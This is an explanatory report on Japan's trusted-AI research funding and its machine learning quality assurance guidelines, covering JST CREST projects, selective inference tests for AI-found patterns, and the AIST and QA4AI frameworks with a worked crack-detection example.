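# JST CREST trusted AI research and Japan's machine learning quality assurance guidelines

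## Why did Japan start funding trusted AI research and writing AI quality guidelines?

Machine learning quality assurance means checking, and producing evidence, that a system which learned its behaviour from data is good enough for its purpose. Japan has pursued it through basic research and practical guidance for developers. In 2020 the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a research funder under the education and science ministry (MEXT), opened an area called "Core technologies for trusted quality AI systems" within CREST, its grant programme for research teams. For developers, QA4AI, a consortium of practitioners and academics, published its AI product quality assurance guidelines in May 2019. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a national laboratory, published its Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline in June 2020.

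The people behind the CREST research and the guidelines had both noticed that established software testing methods work badly on machine learning. They also hoped that Japan, with its tradition of quality management, could turn a solution into a commercial advantage.

### Why ordinary testing does not carry over

A conventional program follows rules that someone wrote. To raise an alarm when a machine overheats, a programmer writes "temperature above 90°C", and a tester checks readings just above and below 90°C. JST's *AI応用システムの安全性・信頼性を確保する新世代ソフトウェア工学の確立* (2018), a policy proposal on software engineering for AI, describes the V-model, the usual process for large systems. Engineers turn the requirements into a basic design, then a detailed design, then code. They then test back up through the same levels, from single units to combinations of units to the whole system. This works if each function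 can be divided cleanly into smaller ones, and if parts that work correctly on their own also work correctly together.

In machine learning, developers supply examples of normal and abnormal readings, and a training algorithm works out the boundary between them, so nobody has to write the rule. Konishi, Oiwa and Seo (小西, 大岩 and 妹尾, 2022), in *機械学習品質マネジメントの体系化に向けて*, see this as the technique's advantage because it produces software for tasks too complicated for people to specify. But testers then have no full specification to test against. Running every line of the code also reveals little, because the software's behaviour depends on numbers set during training. AIST's *Quality assurance for AI/CPS software* says that learned components "will make structural testing of software quite unreliable".

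Volvo, for example, developed and exported a system that detects large animals running into the road. Fukushima (福島, 2020) told reporters in *人間中心社会に向けたAI研究開発の潮流* that it recognised deer and similar animals but not kangaroos. A system can fail this way when an animal is unlike the examples it learned from, even if the programmers made no mistake. Adding kangaroos to the tests would not be enough, because roads also have rain, fog and people stepping out from behind things. Nobody can say when the list of tests is complete, or how many a car must pass to be safe.

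A learned model is statistical and cannot reach 100% accuracy, so one wrong answer does not prove the product defective. The developer and customer have to agree on which errors, and how many, are acceptable. Errors are also difficult to fix. If Volvo's engineers added pictures of kangaroos and trained the model again, the system might respond differently to some deer, because training can change the behaviour of the whole model. Engineers call this property CACE, for "changing anything changes everything". It undermines the V-model, which assumes that a part that has passed its test will keep working. Accidents are also harder to investigate, because a deep neural network lacks the levels that let an investigator narrow down a fault in layered software, and there is seldom a reason for its output that a person can follow.

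Ordinary software is not tested completely either. Several of the experts whom JST interviewed for its proposal said that large systems cannot be checked exhaustively, hardware breaks, and code has bugs. But conventional engineering had a settled way of accepting the remaining risk. JST did not argue that machine learning is inherently less safe, and noted that the learning algorithm's own code is short, which leaves little room for bugs. On this reading, machine learning lacked an agreed basis for deciding that a system had passed enough tests. That is a smaller problem than the loss of all assurance, but still a serious one for anybody who has to sign a contract.

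The gap mattered little while mistakes did little harm. For over ten years, online shops had recommended products and post offices had sorted mail by machine-read addresses. By 2018, companies were trying machine learning in cars. JST proposed judging the need for assurance by how serious a mistake would be, how far the AI's output decides the action, and how hard it is to control the surroundings. In automated driving, mistakes can be serious and the surroundings are hard to control, and the AI's output decides more of the action as the car does more of the driving.

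Companies also had commercial worries. Konishi and colleagues explain that a firm without a recognised method could not reassure its customers or prove that its work was better than its rivals'. After an accident, it could not show that it had taken reasonable care, and so might face excessive product liability. One of JST's interviewees reported that companies often bought and sold trained models with only vague acceptance criteria.

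### From conference talks to a national objective

Japanese researchers began to raise the problem around 2015, and in 2017 it became a regular subject of keynote talks. Hiroshi Maruyama of the AI company Preferred Networks gave the new field its Japanese name, "machine learning engineering". In September 2017 JST's public think tank, the Center for Research and Development Strategy (CRDS), began a preliminary study, and in December it held a workshop where Maruyama spoke.

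Two organisations, MLSE and QA4AI, started in April 2018. MLSE (Machine Learning Systems Engineering) is a research group within the Japan Society for Software Science and Technology and covers all of development, from requirements to operation. More than 500 people, many of them from industry, came to its opening symposium in May. QA4AI had a narrower focus on assuring the quality of AI products. Its 27 founding members were individuals and organisations from industry and academia. By the end of the year it had working groups on automated driving, factories, smart speakers and the generation of 3D animation.

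AIST began in the same fiscal year. According to Konishi and colleagues, it spent one year on a preliminary study and then started a five-year project, under contract to NEDO, the development agency of the economy and industry ministry (METI). So practical work had begun in both places by the time CRDS published its proposal in December 2018.

The proposal called for a new discipline, "AI software engineering", to cover systems that mix conventional code with learned components. In the English summary, JST's *Toward New-generation Software Engineering to Guarantee Safety and Reliability* (2018), CRDS divides the work in two. Approach A gathers lessons from practice, and CRDS expected industry to do this unprompted. Approach B looks for theory and principles, and CRDS wanted the state to pay for it. Under Approach B it named four challenges:

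1. quality assurance of machine learning itself
2. the safety of the whole system around the learned component
3. the "black box" problem, meaning that people cannot interpret the reasons for a model's output
4. ways of combining machine learning with symbolic reasoning, which works from explicit rules and knowledge

CRDS argued that research on quality assurance should start from the data, since the training set largely determines both accuracy and the risk of unexpected behaviour. It wanted theories and measures of what makes a data set good, for fairness as well as accuracy. It also listed test methods that partly make up for the missing specification. Metamorphic testing, for instance, checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should when the input changes in a given way. The tester can therefore derive many new tests from one existing case without knowing the right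 output for every input. Neuron coverage measures how much of a neural network a set of tests activates, so that a tool can generate inputs to activate the rest. CRDS said that the National Institute of Informatics (NII), where Shin Nakajima and Fuyuki Ishikawa worked on such methods, had started early, but that much of the theory was still missing.

The second challenge is to make a system safe when no one can guarantee its learned component. Designers can monitor the component's inputs and outputs and switch to a recovery routine when something looks wrong. They can also use conventional methods to define a range of safe actions and let the model choose only among them. These safeguards may matter more to the buyer of a finished product than any test of the model alone.

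CRDS also wanted the state to define the problem but leave the technique open, run several approaches in parallel, and use stage gates, which are review points at which a funder drops weaker projects. Work should start with automated driving and extend to other fields later. A central body should coordinate academic research, trials in real applications and the writing of standards, and keep the three in close contact. CRDS also wanted the government to look into safety standards and third-party evaluation.

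Much of the case was about trade. JST warned that without quality standards, cheap and poor AI products from abroad might flood the home market, cause accidents and bring on strict regulation that would shrink Japan's own industry. AIST's reasoning was similar. Konishi and colleagues thought it hard to match the United States and China in developing AI, but saw a chance for Japan to lead in managing its quality. Yoshiki Seo, who launched the AIST project, also had a more practical reason. In *AIセーフティーとリスクマネジメントについて*, Seo (2025) writes that companies cannot use AI without taking risks, and he wanted a standard that would define how much is enough. The pessimism about development has proved justified. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* reports that the plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025, describes Japan as falling further behind each year. The plan also keeps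 the aim to "create reliable AI".

The idea entered policy under the name "Trusted Quality AI". According to JST's *AIソフトウェア工学* (2023), the business federation Keidanren used the phrase in February 2019. In March the government adopted its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which include fairness, accountability and transparency. In June its AI Strategy 2019 made Trusted Quality AI a core subject of AI research, as the technical means of meeting those principles. The CRDS proposal came first and favored the same direction, but industry and government advisers were by then thinking along similar lines, so the order of events alone does not show how much the proposal influenced the strategy.

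MEXT turned the strategy into a research goal in 2020. MEXT's *Trusted AI* summarises this strategic objective as three targets: new technologies that overcome the limits of current AI, technologies for the reliability and safety of AI systems, and technologies for reliable data and for human decision-making and consensus. MEXT observed that "the industry has begun to consider solutions by consortiums, etc." and reserved the fundamental technology for itself. This division of work is close to CRDS's division between Approach A and Approach B.

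The objective led to two JST research areas, the CREST area under Akiko Aizawa of NII and a PRESTO area under Hiroki Arimura of Hokkaido University. PRESTO is JST's programme of grants to individual researchers.

Quality assurance became somewhat less prominent. It was the first of four challenges in 2018, but none of MEXT's three later targets mentions it. JST's *研究領域「信頼される AI システムを支える基盤技術」研究領域中間評価用資料* (2025), a file for the CREST area's mid-term evaluation, lists nine examples of suitable topics that JST gave applicants. One was technology for the reliability, safety and quality assurance of AI systems as a whole. The file also centres the area's aims on the person who trusts an AI system, which is a wider concern than testing. Aizawa's area had no stage gates and gave each team a five-year budget for stability. For PRESTO, JST's *The Fundamental Technologies for Trustworthy AI* mentions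 quality assurance as one of several needs and lists methods for designing, developing and operating AI systems among its topics.

### Who paid for what

Funding followed the division of work between two ministries, METI and MEXT. Two Japanese-German declarations from 2019 show this division before either the strategy or the CREST area existed. In its declaration with the German research ministry (BMBF), METI undertook to lead on explainable AI and "assurance of the quality of AI". In a parallel declaration with BMBF, MEXT took on training people and "innovative fundamental AI technologies". JST's 2023 survey lists the resulting programmes and, in a footnote, traces the AIST guideline to NEDO.

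| Work | Source of money | Ministry | Period | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERATO MMSD, led by Ichiro Hasuo | JST | MEXT | October 2016 to March 2025 | Formal methods (mathematical proof of a system's properties) for cyber-physical systems such as self-driving cars |
| Engineerable AI, led by Fuyuki Ishikawa | JST (Mirai programme) | MEXT | From April 2020 | Building, testing and repairing deep learning systems |
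| CREST trusted AI area | JST | MEXT | Fiscal 2020 to 2027 | Team research on trusted AI |
| PRESTO trusted AI area | JST | MEXT | From fiscal 2020 | Individual research on trusted AI |
| AIST guideline | NEDO, then METI directly | METI | From fiscal 2018 | Quality management for machine learning |
| QA4AI guidelines | No JST or NEDO grant listed | None listed | From April 2018 | Quality assurance of AI products |

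NEDO supported AIST until the end of fiscal 2023, and METI has funded AIST directly since then, according to PMI Japan (2024). QA4AI's funding is less clear. JST traces the group to its 27 founders but names no funder. IPSJ, the Information Processing Society of Japan, presented the guidelines in 2022 as the product of open discussion among industry, government and academia, a description that does not identify who paid for the work.

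Engineerable AI has the clearest connection to the CRDS study. Akira Maeda, who supervised the "super smart society" part of the Mirai programme, spoke at the December 2017 workshop about the theme of his next call for proposals. In November 2018 Mirai, rather than CREST, began funding an exploratory project on highly reliable machine learning systems, the forerunner of Engineerable AI.

The CREST area and the two guidelines therefore began in parallel, and neither was commissioned by the other. The first editions of the guidelines could not have drawn on CREST research, because QA4AI published in May 2019 and AIST in June 2020, before the first CREST teams started in October 2020. The CREST area worked toward an objective that MEXT had set, while AIST answered to NEDO. In 2022, the committee that wrote the AIST guideline had members from twelve companies, NII and Tokyo University of Science,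 and observers from METI, NEDO and the Information-technology Promotion Agency, but no one from MEXT or JST.

The people involved knew of each other's work. CRDS had interviewed Nakajima, Ishikawa, Hasuo and two senior AIST staff for its proposal. But Japan did not build the central body that CRDS had asked for in 2018 to bring research, trials and standards together. JST was still recommending one in its 2023 survey.

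## What did CREST fund, and what did it add to testing and assuring AI?

JST called for proposals in 2020, 2021 and 2022. It received 128 applications and accepted 12, or 9%, according to its mid-term file of February 2025. The 12 projects share about 3.7 billion yen, roughly 300 million each. Each lasts five and a half years, and the last three end in March 2028. In the second and third rounds, JST also invited joint proposals with French teams, but it accepted none of the eight it received.

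Applicants had to say what they meant by "trusted AI" and how they would evaluate it. JST did not impose a common definition, and the teams ended up with quite different ones.

JST (2022) still listed quality assurance of whole AI systems as an example topic in the final call, and the mid-term file matches three teams to that topic.

Hisashi Kashima's team at Kyoto University studies "human computation", in which people and AI share a task. Online workers label much of the data that models learn from, and some label it badly. The team found ways to combine this cheap, weak information with scarcer information from experts, which comes close to CRDS's advice to start quality assurance from the data. The team also worked on fairness and privacy, and built a platform for data analysis competitions. An education company uses some of the team's modelling to follow students' progress in online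 courses.

Shinya Takamaeda's team at the University of Tokyo works on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their raw data. It defines trust as four requirements: privacy, fair access to the benefits, adaptation to changing conditions and low energy use. Its results include an energy-saving chip for neural networks and a study of attacks that plant hidden behaviour in a shared model. One group built a landslide monitoring system that uses satellite data and is moving from trials towards regular use.

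Atsushi Shimada's team at Kyushu University analyses data from teaching. Its models predict early in a course which students may drop out, and show which study habits are associated with good grades. The team wants quick results that teachers can understand and that carry over to other courses.

As JST describes them, these projects build good properties into particular kinds of system, but do not give a developer and a customer a general way to decide whether a product has passed.

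The remaining projects cover an even wider range of subjects. Isao Echizen's team detects fake media and has licensed its detector to companies. Takayuki Ito's team builds software agents that moderate online discussions, and has tried them in Afghanistan and Indonesia. Masataka Goto of AIST leads work on music recommendation that listeners can inspect and adjust. Kensaku Mori's team develops surgical robots. Seiji Yamada's team wants to stop doctors from trusting an AI too much or too little when they read chest X-rays. The other teams work on explanations in ordinary language (Kentaro Inui), on finding causes in data (Shohei Shimizu) and on joining machine learning to symbolic reasoning (Mahito Sugiyama). Sugiyama's team added logical rules to an object recogniser for self-driving cars and took first and third place in a 2023 competition.

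The clearest method for assurance came from a team led by Ichiro Takeuchi of Nagoya University. JST had matched the team to a different topic, explaining the grounds for an AI's decisions, and funded it with 307 million yen over the five and a half years from 2021. JST's *Trusted quality AI systems* describes the team's aim as statistical testing that stays valid for "adaptively constructed AI-driven hypotheses", meaning claims that an AI system formed by looking at the data.

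### Testing a pattern that the model picked

Statisticians often judge a finding by its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the data held only noise. A common rule is to accept findings with a p-value below 0.05. The usual calculation assumes that someone chose what to test before seeing the data. But a machine learning system searches the data first and reports whatever stands out, so the usual p-value makes its findings look stronger than they are.

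Suppose a factory's monitoring software gives each part a score. For sound parts, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An engineer examines only parts that score above 1.5, and one of them scores 2.0. If the engineer ignores this selection, the one-sided p-value is the probability that a sound part scores above 2.0, which is 0.023, so the part looks faulty.

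But the engineer would never have examined a part that scored below 1.5. Out of 1,000 sound parts, about 67 score above 1.5 and about 23 score above 2.0. So about a third of the sound parts that reach the engineer look at least this bad:

P(score > 2.0, given score > 1.5) = 0.023 / 0.067 = 0.34

A p-value of 0.34 is no reason to suspect a fault. After this correction, a part would need a score of about 2.7 to reach a p-value of 0.05. An engineer who skipped the correction and applied the 0.05 rule would flag about three quarters of the sound parts examined as faulty.

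Statisticians first developed this correction, called selective inference, for choosing variables in linear regression, and Takeuchi's team has extended it to deep learning. Takeuchi (2026), in *Data-Driven Experimental Design Team*, compares the problem to searching a rubbish heap for treasure. Even if the heap holds only rubbish, a powerful model will find the piece that looks most like treasure.

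In the factory example the selection rule is a single cut-off. In a neural network it may depend on millions of calculations, and the tester needs to know which other data would have led to the same selection. Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Choose the quantity to test, such as the difference between two averages.
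2. Hold everything else about the data fixed and vary only that quantity. The possible datasets then lie along a line.
3. Run the algorithm along the line and record every stretch where it makes the same selection as before.
4. Calculate the p-value from a normal distribution restricted to those stretches.

For the factory part, step 3 gives a single range, all values above 1.5. If there is no real effect, the resulting p-value falls below 0.05 in exactly 5% of cases, however the algorithm made its choice. This assumes that the noise is normally distributed and that the tester knows its variance and correlations.

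Simpler corrections greatly reduce statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. One uses half of the data for selection and the other half for testing, so each step has less data. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of selections the algorithm could have made, a number with 78 digits for a region in an image of only 256 pixels.

### The attention map test of 2024

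JST's file illustrates the method with a test from *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2024), a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML. A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into patches and gives them different weights, called attention. An attention map shows which patches got the most weight. The network highlights something even in a scan of a healthy brain, so a doctor might mistake a bright spot on the map for evidence of a tumour.

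The test compares the average brightness of the pixels inside the highlighted region with the average outside it. The null hypothesis is that the two true averages are equal. The selection is the exact set of pixels whose attention exceeds a threshold.

Shiraishi and colleagues first tried the test on artificial images of pure noise, 1,000 for each setting. They varied the image size from 64 to 4,096 pixels and used four networks, the largest with 12.7 million parameters. The selective test kept false positives to the intended 5%. The ordinary test and a permutation test, which shuffles the pixels to see what chance would produce, did not. The Bonferroni correction also kept false positives down but missed far more real signals.

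They then used brain scans, 939 with tumours and 941 without, and kept 239 of those with tumours and 141 of those without for testing. The ordinary p-values were small even for healthy brains. The selective p-values were generally large for healthy brains and small for those with tumours. For one healthy brain, the ordinary p-value was 0.000 and the selective p-value was 0.801.

This is good evidence that the correction matters. However, a small p-value means only that the highlighted region differs in brightness by more than noise would usually produce, not that the network based its diagnosis on that region or that the diagnosis is right. This version of the test could miss a tumour that changed the texture of the tissue but not its average brightness, although Shiraishi and colleagues note that other image features could be used instead of brightness.

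The test also depends on the noise being normally distributed. When the team tried five other kinds of noise, the test was too cautious for one, produced slightly too many false positives for three, and seemed to fail for the fifth, a skewed distribution. The search in step 3 also relied on rules of thumb about how fast attention changes along the line. The team used networks that were tiny by today's standards and did not know whether these rules would hold for more complex transformers.

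The paper's acknowledgements list grants from both CREST and NEDO, the agency that paid for the AIST guideline. The work therefore had money from both ministries, but a shared funder does not show that the paper influenced the guideline.

### From hand-made tests to software

Until 2024 each new kind of model needed its own mathematical derivation and its own program, which few people could write. Takeuchi's annual report for fiscal 2024 describes a way to avoid this for piecewise linear networks, which can be split into regions where the output is a linear function of the input. Most convolutional networks, a common type for images, qualify. The team worked out the selection conditions once for each type of layer, so a user can now save a trained network in ONNX, a standard file format, and the software calculates selective p-values without further programming. The attention maps of 2024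 are not piecewise linear, so they still need the slower search.

A companion tool covers data analysis pipelines. An analyst may fill in missing values, remove outliers and then choose the variables that seem to matter, and each step can bias the final test. The team presented a test for such pipelines at ICML in 2025. *Statistical Testing Framework for Clustering Pipelines by Selective Inference* (2026) provides one for pipelines that sort data into groups. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the field, cites the 2025 paper.

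These tools work only with components whose conditions somebody has already derived. In August 2026 Katsuoka and colleagues, with CREST funding, removed that restriction for a large class of algorithms. Their library, AutoSI, lets the user write the algorithm as ordinary Python-style code. Each time the code compares two quantities, the library calculates how far the data could move along the line before the result of the comparison changed. It then restarts just past that point and repeats the process until it has covered the line.

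AutoSI can handle any algorithm that always gives the same output for the same data, uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and makes its decisions by comparing the results. One example is the lasso, a popular method for choosing variables, with its settings tuned by cross-validation. No earlier exact method could handle that case.

In simulations with 20 candidate variables, AutoSI kept the false positive rate at 5%. Katsuoka and colleagues also tried it on samples of 100 observations from seven public datasets. With the tuned lasso, it declared 34% of the tested variables significant in red wine data, compared with 13% for the Bonferroni correction. In aerofoil data, the figures were 84% and 65%. Nobody knows which associations in the public datasets are genuine, so the evidence that the extra detections are sound comes from the simulations and the proof. AutoSI takes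 longer to run as the algorithm becomes more complex. Transformers fall outside the class of algorithms it covers because their attention calculation uses exponentials.

*Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a test for differences between groups that deep learning finds in data. Biologists, for instance, compress measurements of thousands of genes with a neural network, sort the cells into groups and ask which genes differ between them. An ordinary test is biased because the algorithm formed the groups based on their differences. Splitting the data does not help much, because the groups found in one half have no exact counterpart in the other. In simulations, the new test kept false positives under control and had more power than the cautious alternatives. The guarantee on false positives holds only if the user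 trained the network on separate data.

The method has become much easier to use in two years, but it still tests whether a pattern could be noise. None of these tests would have revealed Volvo's problem with kangaroos, because they do not check whether the training data cover what a product will encounter on the road. They are more useful when a company acts on something that AI has found, such as a machine setting that seems to cause defects, because a false finding could lead to an expensive change that does not reduce the defects.

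JST's file reports that the team is doing joint research on AI-based products and their quality assurance with three private companies and three manufacturers, and has given eight seminars for four manufacturing firms. JST does not name the partners or say what came of the work, so this is evidence that industry is interested, but not yet that the research has improved any products.

Takeuchi's team is building a database of lymphoma images with Kurume University Hospital. In fiscal 2024 the team prepared a pathology image platform, Q-path, to run its statistical tests, so that a pathologist could see how reliable an AI's finding is. The team had yet to try this in clinical work.

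### Systems with an AI part

Assurance of a car or a robot has to cover the whole machine. CREST funded research on this through a different area, on mathematical information platforms, which started in 2019 under Naonori Ueda. In that area, Kohei Suenaga of Kyoto University leads a project on the formal analysis of cyber-physical systems (systems in which software controls something physical) with AI parts.

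Formal methods normally need a precise model of the system, which engineers seldom have for a neural network. Suenaga's project plan therefore proposes a "grey-box" approach, which checks a system before use and monitors it in operation without a detailed model of its internals. The methods must also handle continuous quantities, such as a car's speed, alongside the software's discrete steps, and account for the AI component's learning.

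The plan was to carry out case studies on models of self-driving cars and, by the end, produce a platform for designing such systems safely. A French team, including a start-up that makes design and verification tools, was to join the work, and the longer-term targets were the car and aerospace industries. If the plan works, it would come closer than selective inference to the whole-system safety that CRDS asked for.

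### How the projects were judged, and what came next

In October 2023, JST reviewed the five projects from 2020. The reviewers were Aizawa and the area's twelve advisors, with nobody from outside. They praised all five projects, most warmly Echizen's work on fake media and Goto's on music recommendation, but told Inui's team that the two halves of its project were poorly connected. Two other criticisms bear directly on assurance. The reviewers asked Ito's team to settle how it would objectively evaluate a "better" group decision, and Mori's team to develop measures of reliability for its medical robots.

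JST's separate evaluation of the whole area, *CREST｢信頼される AIシステムを支える基盤技術｣研究領域中間評価報告書*, rates it as excellent and counts 576 refereed papers, six patent applications and 128 awards. Nearly every team had released software or data. But the evaluators found too little cooperation between the teams, and suggested seeking advice from specialists in machine learning quality assurance. They also wanted researchers to explain under what conditions their technology works and how far any guarantee extends. Takeuchi's papers already do this fairly well, since they state their assumptions and report where the tests break down.

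The terms of the five projects from 2020 ended in March 2026. JST planned final evaluations for them and for the four projects from 2021, so the 2023 evaluations are interim.

JST has since moved on to other questions about AI. In 2024 it opened a PRESTO area, led by Takeuchi, on using AI and robots to change how research and development is done. A newer CREST area concerns a society in which people and AI live and work together. One of its projects, *The Nexus of Human-LLM Interaction*, studies how people and language models communicate. It runs from October 2025 to March 2031 under Daisuke Bekki, a linguist who had worked in Inui's team.

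## What do the AIST and QA4AI guidelines ask developers to do?

Both guidelines break machine learning quality assurance into tasks that a team can plan, divide up and record. The AIST guideline asks developers to start with the user of the finished product and work back to the data and the model, with required levels along the way. QA4AI asks them to examine a product along five axes, each with a checklist, and advises them to keep the axes in balance.

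For example, a factory might use a camera to look for cracks in newly made parts. The factory has three kinds of lighting (bright, dim and angled) and uses four materials, and the cracks are either hairline or wide. For cracked parts, there are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations of lighting, material and crack width.

### From the user's needs to a required level

AIST separates quality into three layers. Quality in use is what people get from the whole product, in this case that few cracked parts leave the factory. External quality is what the learned component must do to achieve that, such as recognising cracks under all three kinds of lighting. Internal quality covers the properties that developers can measure or build in, such as whether the training photographs include some taken in dim light. Developers work on the internal qualities until the component reaches the required external quality.

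AIST's fourth edition, published in December 2023, sets out five external qualities. It leaves quality in use open, because that depends on the application.

| External quality | Levels | What decides the level |
|---|---|---|
| Risk avoidance | AISL 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1, 2, 3, 4 | How bad the harm could be, and whether a person can prevent it |
| AI performance | AIPL 0 to 2 | How firmly the product must meet a performance target |
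| Fairness | AIFL 0 to 2 | Whether law, society or the product's purpose calls for equal treatment |
| Privacy | AIPrL 0 to 2 | What protection personal data need |
| AI security | None of its own | A risk assessment, guided by the other four |

Risk avoidance has the finest scale. Levels 1 to 4 roughly match the safety levels of IEC 61508, the international standard for safety functions in industrial systems. That standard puts everything milder into a single class with no requirements. AIST split this class into three, because many uses of machine learning risk only small losses. For economic harm, developers read the level from this table:

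| Result of an error | Nobody can step in | A person monitors and can step in | A person always checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight loss of profit | AISL 1 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
| Concrete loss that the company cannot ignore | AISL 2 | AISL 1 | AISL 0.2 |
| Serious damage to operations | AISL 3 | AISL 2 | AISL 1 |
| Threat to the company's survival | AISL 4 | AISL 3 | AISL 2 |

If a missed crack causes a concrete loss, the camera needs AISL 2 when it works alone but only AISL 0.2 when a worker checks every part. A separate table covers injuries. If a cracked part could kill someone, the team must first apply IEC 61508 or the equivalent standard for its industry and take the level from that standard.

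Developers can also lower the level required of a learned component by one if they add conventional software that monitors and corrects the model's output, and can assure that software by established methods. AIST sets no criteria for components that need AISL 3 or 4, and instead tells developers to redesign the system so that it depends less on the model. This approach is close to the safeguards CRDS recommended in 2018.

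The other qualities take less work for this camera. Performance is at AIPL 2 if the contract makes a certain detection rate a condition of acceptance, and would be at AIPL 1 if the rate were only a target the team tries to reach. Fairness is level 0. AIST itself uses damage detection as an example, because if the system becomes better at finding one kind of damage, nobody should make it worse at that kind to match the others. Privacy is also level 0 if the photographs show only parts.

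### What the team has to show

The levels then determine how much work the team does on 14 internal qualities, in five groups:

| Group | Internal qualities |
|---|---|
| A. Analysis and data design | Analysis of the underlying problem; analysis of the conditions of use; design of the data |
| B. Datasets | Coverage; uniformity; adequacy of each item; adequacy for particular external qualities |
| C. Model | Correctness on the prepared data; stability on new data; adequacy for particular external qualities |
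| D. Software | Reliability of the program; other reliability, such as security |
| E. Operation | Continuous monitoring and recording; keeping quality up over time |

For most of these, AIST defines three grades of work, Lv1 to Lv3. AISL 0.1 or AIPL 1 calls for at least Lv1, and AISL 0.2 or AIPL 2 for at least Lv2. AISL 1 calls for Lv3. From AISL 2 upwards, Lv3 still applies, but AIST has not yet decided what to add. The crack camera, with a worker checking every part and a detection rate in the contract, needs at least Lv2 for both AISL and AIPL.

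The team first lists the conditions that matter, which AIST calls attributes. Lighting, material and crack type are attributes of the camera's task. The team must choose how detailed to make the list, and can leave minor details for the model to learn. But if they leave out something important, they may not notice until the final system test or until the product is in use, because the training and test data will probably have the same gap. Volvo's kangaroos are an example. A team that listed animals by export market would have had a chance to notice that kangaroos were missing.

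The team also records which combinations cannot occur. If one of the four materials never develops hairline cracks, the team can exclude three of the 24 combinations. Without this record, nobody could tell later whether a gap in the data was deliberate or a mistake.

### How many combinations are enough?

AIST suggests testing every combination when there are no more than about 10 to 20. The camera example has 24, slightly more than that, so the team might photograph them all anyway or select some. Real systems can easily have 10,000 or more, and then the team has to select.

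A common way to select is pair-wise coverage, in which every pair of values appears together at least once. The camera has 26 such pairs: 12 of lighting and material, six of lighting and crack type, and eight of material and crack type. Each of the 12 pairs of lighting and material needs its own test, so 12 is the minimum. It is also enough:

| | Material 1 | Material 2 | Material 3 | Material 4 |
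|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | hairline | wide | hairline | wide |
| Dim | wide | hairline | wide | hairline |
| Angled | hairline | wide | hairline | wide |

This halves the work, but it leaves 12 combinations untested, including a hairline crack in material 1 under dim light. If the camera fails only when those three conditions coincide, the test will miss the fault.

AIST's requirements differ by level:

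- At Lv1, the team sets up test cases for the main risks, for risks that arise from a combination of factors, and for major risks under important differences in the surroundings. There is no fixed coverage rule.
- At Lv2, the team must in principle also achieve pair-wise coverage for especially important risks. AIST defines this more narrowly than usual: the risky value must appear with each value of every other attribute.
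- At Lv3, the team chooses a coverage rule on engineering grounds, such as all pairs or all triples, and makes it as strict as the use and the risk require.

Suppose the team decides that hairline cracks are the only especially important risk. Lv2 then requires hairline cracks under each of the three kinds of lighting and on each of the four materials. Four well-chosen combinations can cover these seven pairs, in addition to whatever Lv1 requires. A team that tests all 12 combinations in the table therefore goes beyond AIST's pair-wise rule for this risk at Lv2. At Lv3, a rule based on pairs would require 12 combinations and a rule based on triples would require all 24, and the team would have to justify its choice of rule.

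These numbers cover only cracked parts. The team also needs photographs of sound parts under the 12 combinations of lighting and material, because otherwise a camera that rejected every part would pass.

### Evidence on data, model and operation

Each combination needs more than one photograph. At Lv1, the team checks that every case has sufficient training and test data and records how it avoided bias in collecting them. At Lv2, it also estimates how often each case occurs and checks the data against that estimate. It also checks the data within each case, for instance to see whether all the photographs of dim light came from one machine. Lv3 adds some measure of how well the data cover each case.

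Coverage can conflict with uniformity, meaning that the data contain each situation as often as it really occurs. In AIST's example, an event that happens once in a million times needs 100 training examples, so a dataset that kept the true proportions would need 100 million items. A team concerned with safety may therefore include a far higher proportion of cracked parts than the factory produces, which makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary parts. A shop that forecasts its sales might instead keep the true proportions and accept poor forecasts for the one or two snowy days a year.

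The labels also need rules, because two workers may disagree about whether a faint line is a crack or a scratch. Even at Lv1, AIST asks for a common standard or a second check. At Lv2, the team writes down in advance how much disagreement it will accept and records how it settled doubtful cases.

The team must decide the model's acceptable error rate before the test, and may set different limits for missed cracks and false alarms. At Lv2, the team tests the model on real photographs and, where possible, on artificially altered ones. It also records how well the model resists adversarial data, meaning inputs that someone has changed slightly to cause an error. Lv3 requires some guarantee of how the model behaves on data outside its datasets, which is difficult because the techniques are, according to AIST, still at the research stage.

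AIST treats explainability as a possible means of showing quality, but does not require a model whose reasoning people can follow. It notes that even a fully explained program can fail in a complicated environment. MEXT and the CREST area gave explanation more weight.

After delivery, the factory might change the finish of a material, or its lamps might fade. The team therefore monitors the camera, keeps records and checks that retraining for a new finish does not worsen performance on the old ones.

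### How the AIST guideline grew

The experts on the committee behind the guideline contributed their own technical views, not those of their employers.

The first edition of AIST's guideline, published in June 2020, had eight internal qualities. In the second, of July 2021, AIST split one of them into the adequacy of data and the correctness of the model, and sorted the resulting nine into groups. Its English translation, *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2022), has three external qualities: risk avoidance, performance and fairness. A third edition followed in August 2022. By the fourth, privacy and AI security had been added to the external qualities. The fourth edition also added five internal qualities, including the analysis of the underlying problem and continuous monitoring. The guideline's publication list gives the English version of the fourth edition as forthcoming,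 so readers who don't know Japanese have to use the third.

### QA4AI's five axes

QA4AI's guidelines have no ladder of levels to climb. Developers examine the product along five axes instead, and the checklists prompt them to look for weaknesses. For the crack camera, the axes might lead to questions like these:

| Axis | What it concerns | A question about the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Data Integrity | Whether the data are sound, sufficient and representative | Did the team keep the test photographs out of the training data? |
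| Model Robustness | Whether the model is accurate and copes with new or noisy inputs | Does it still find hairline cracks when the lens is dusty? |
| System Quality | Whether the whole product is useful and limits the damage when the model is wrong | Can a worker overrule the camera? |
| Process Agility | How quickly the team can improve the product or withdraw a bad update | How soon could the camera handle a fifth material? |
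| Customer Expectation | What the customer expects, and how well they understand the limits of AI | Does the factory think the camera will catch every crack? |

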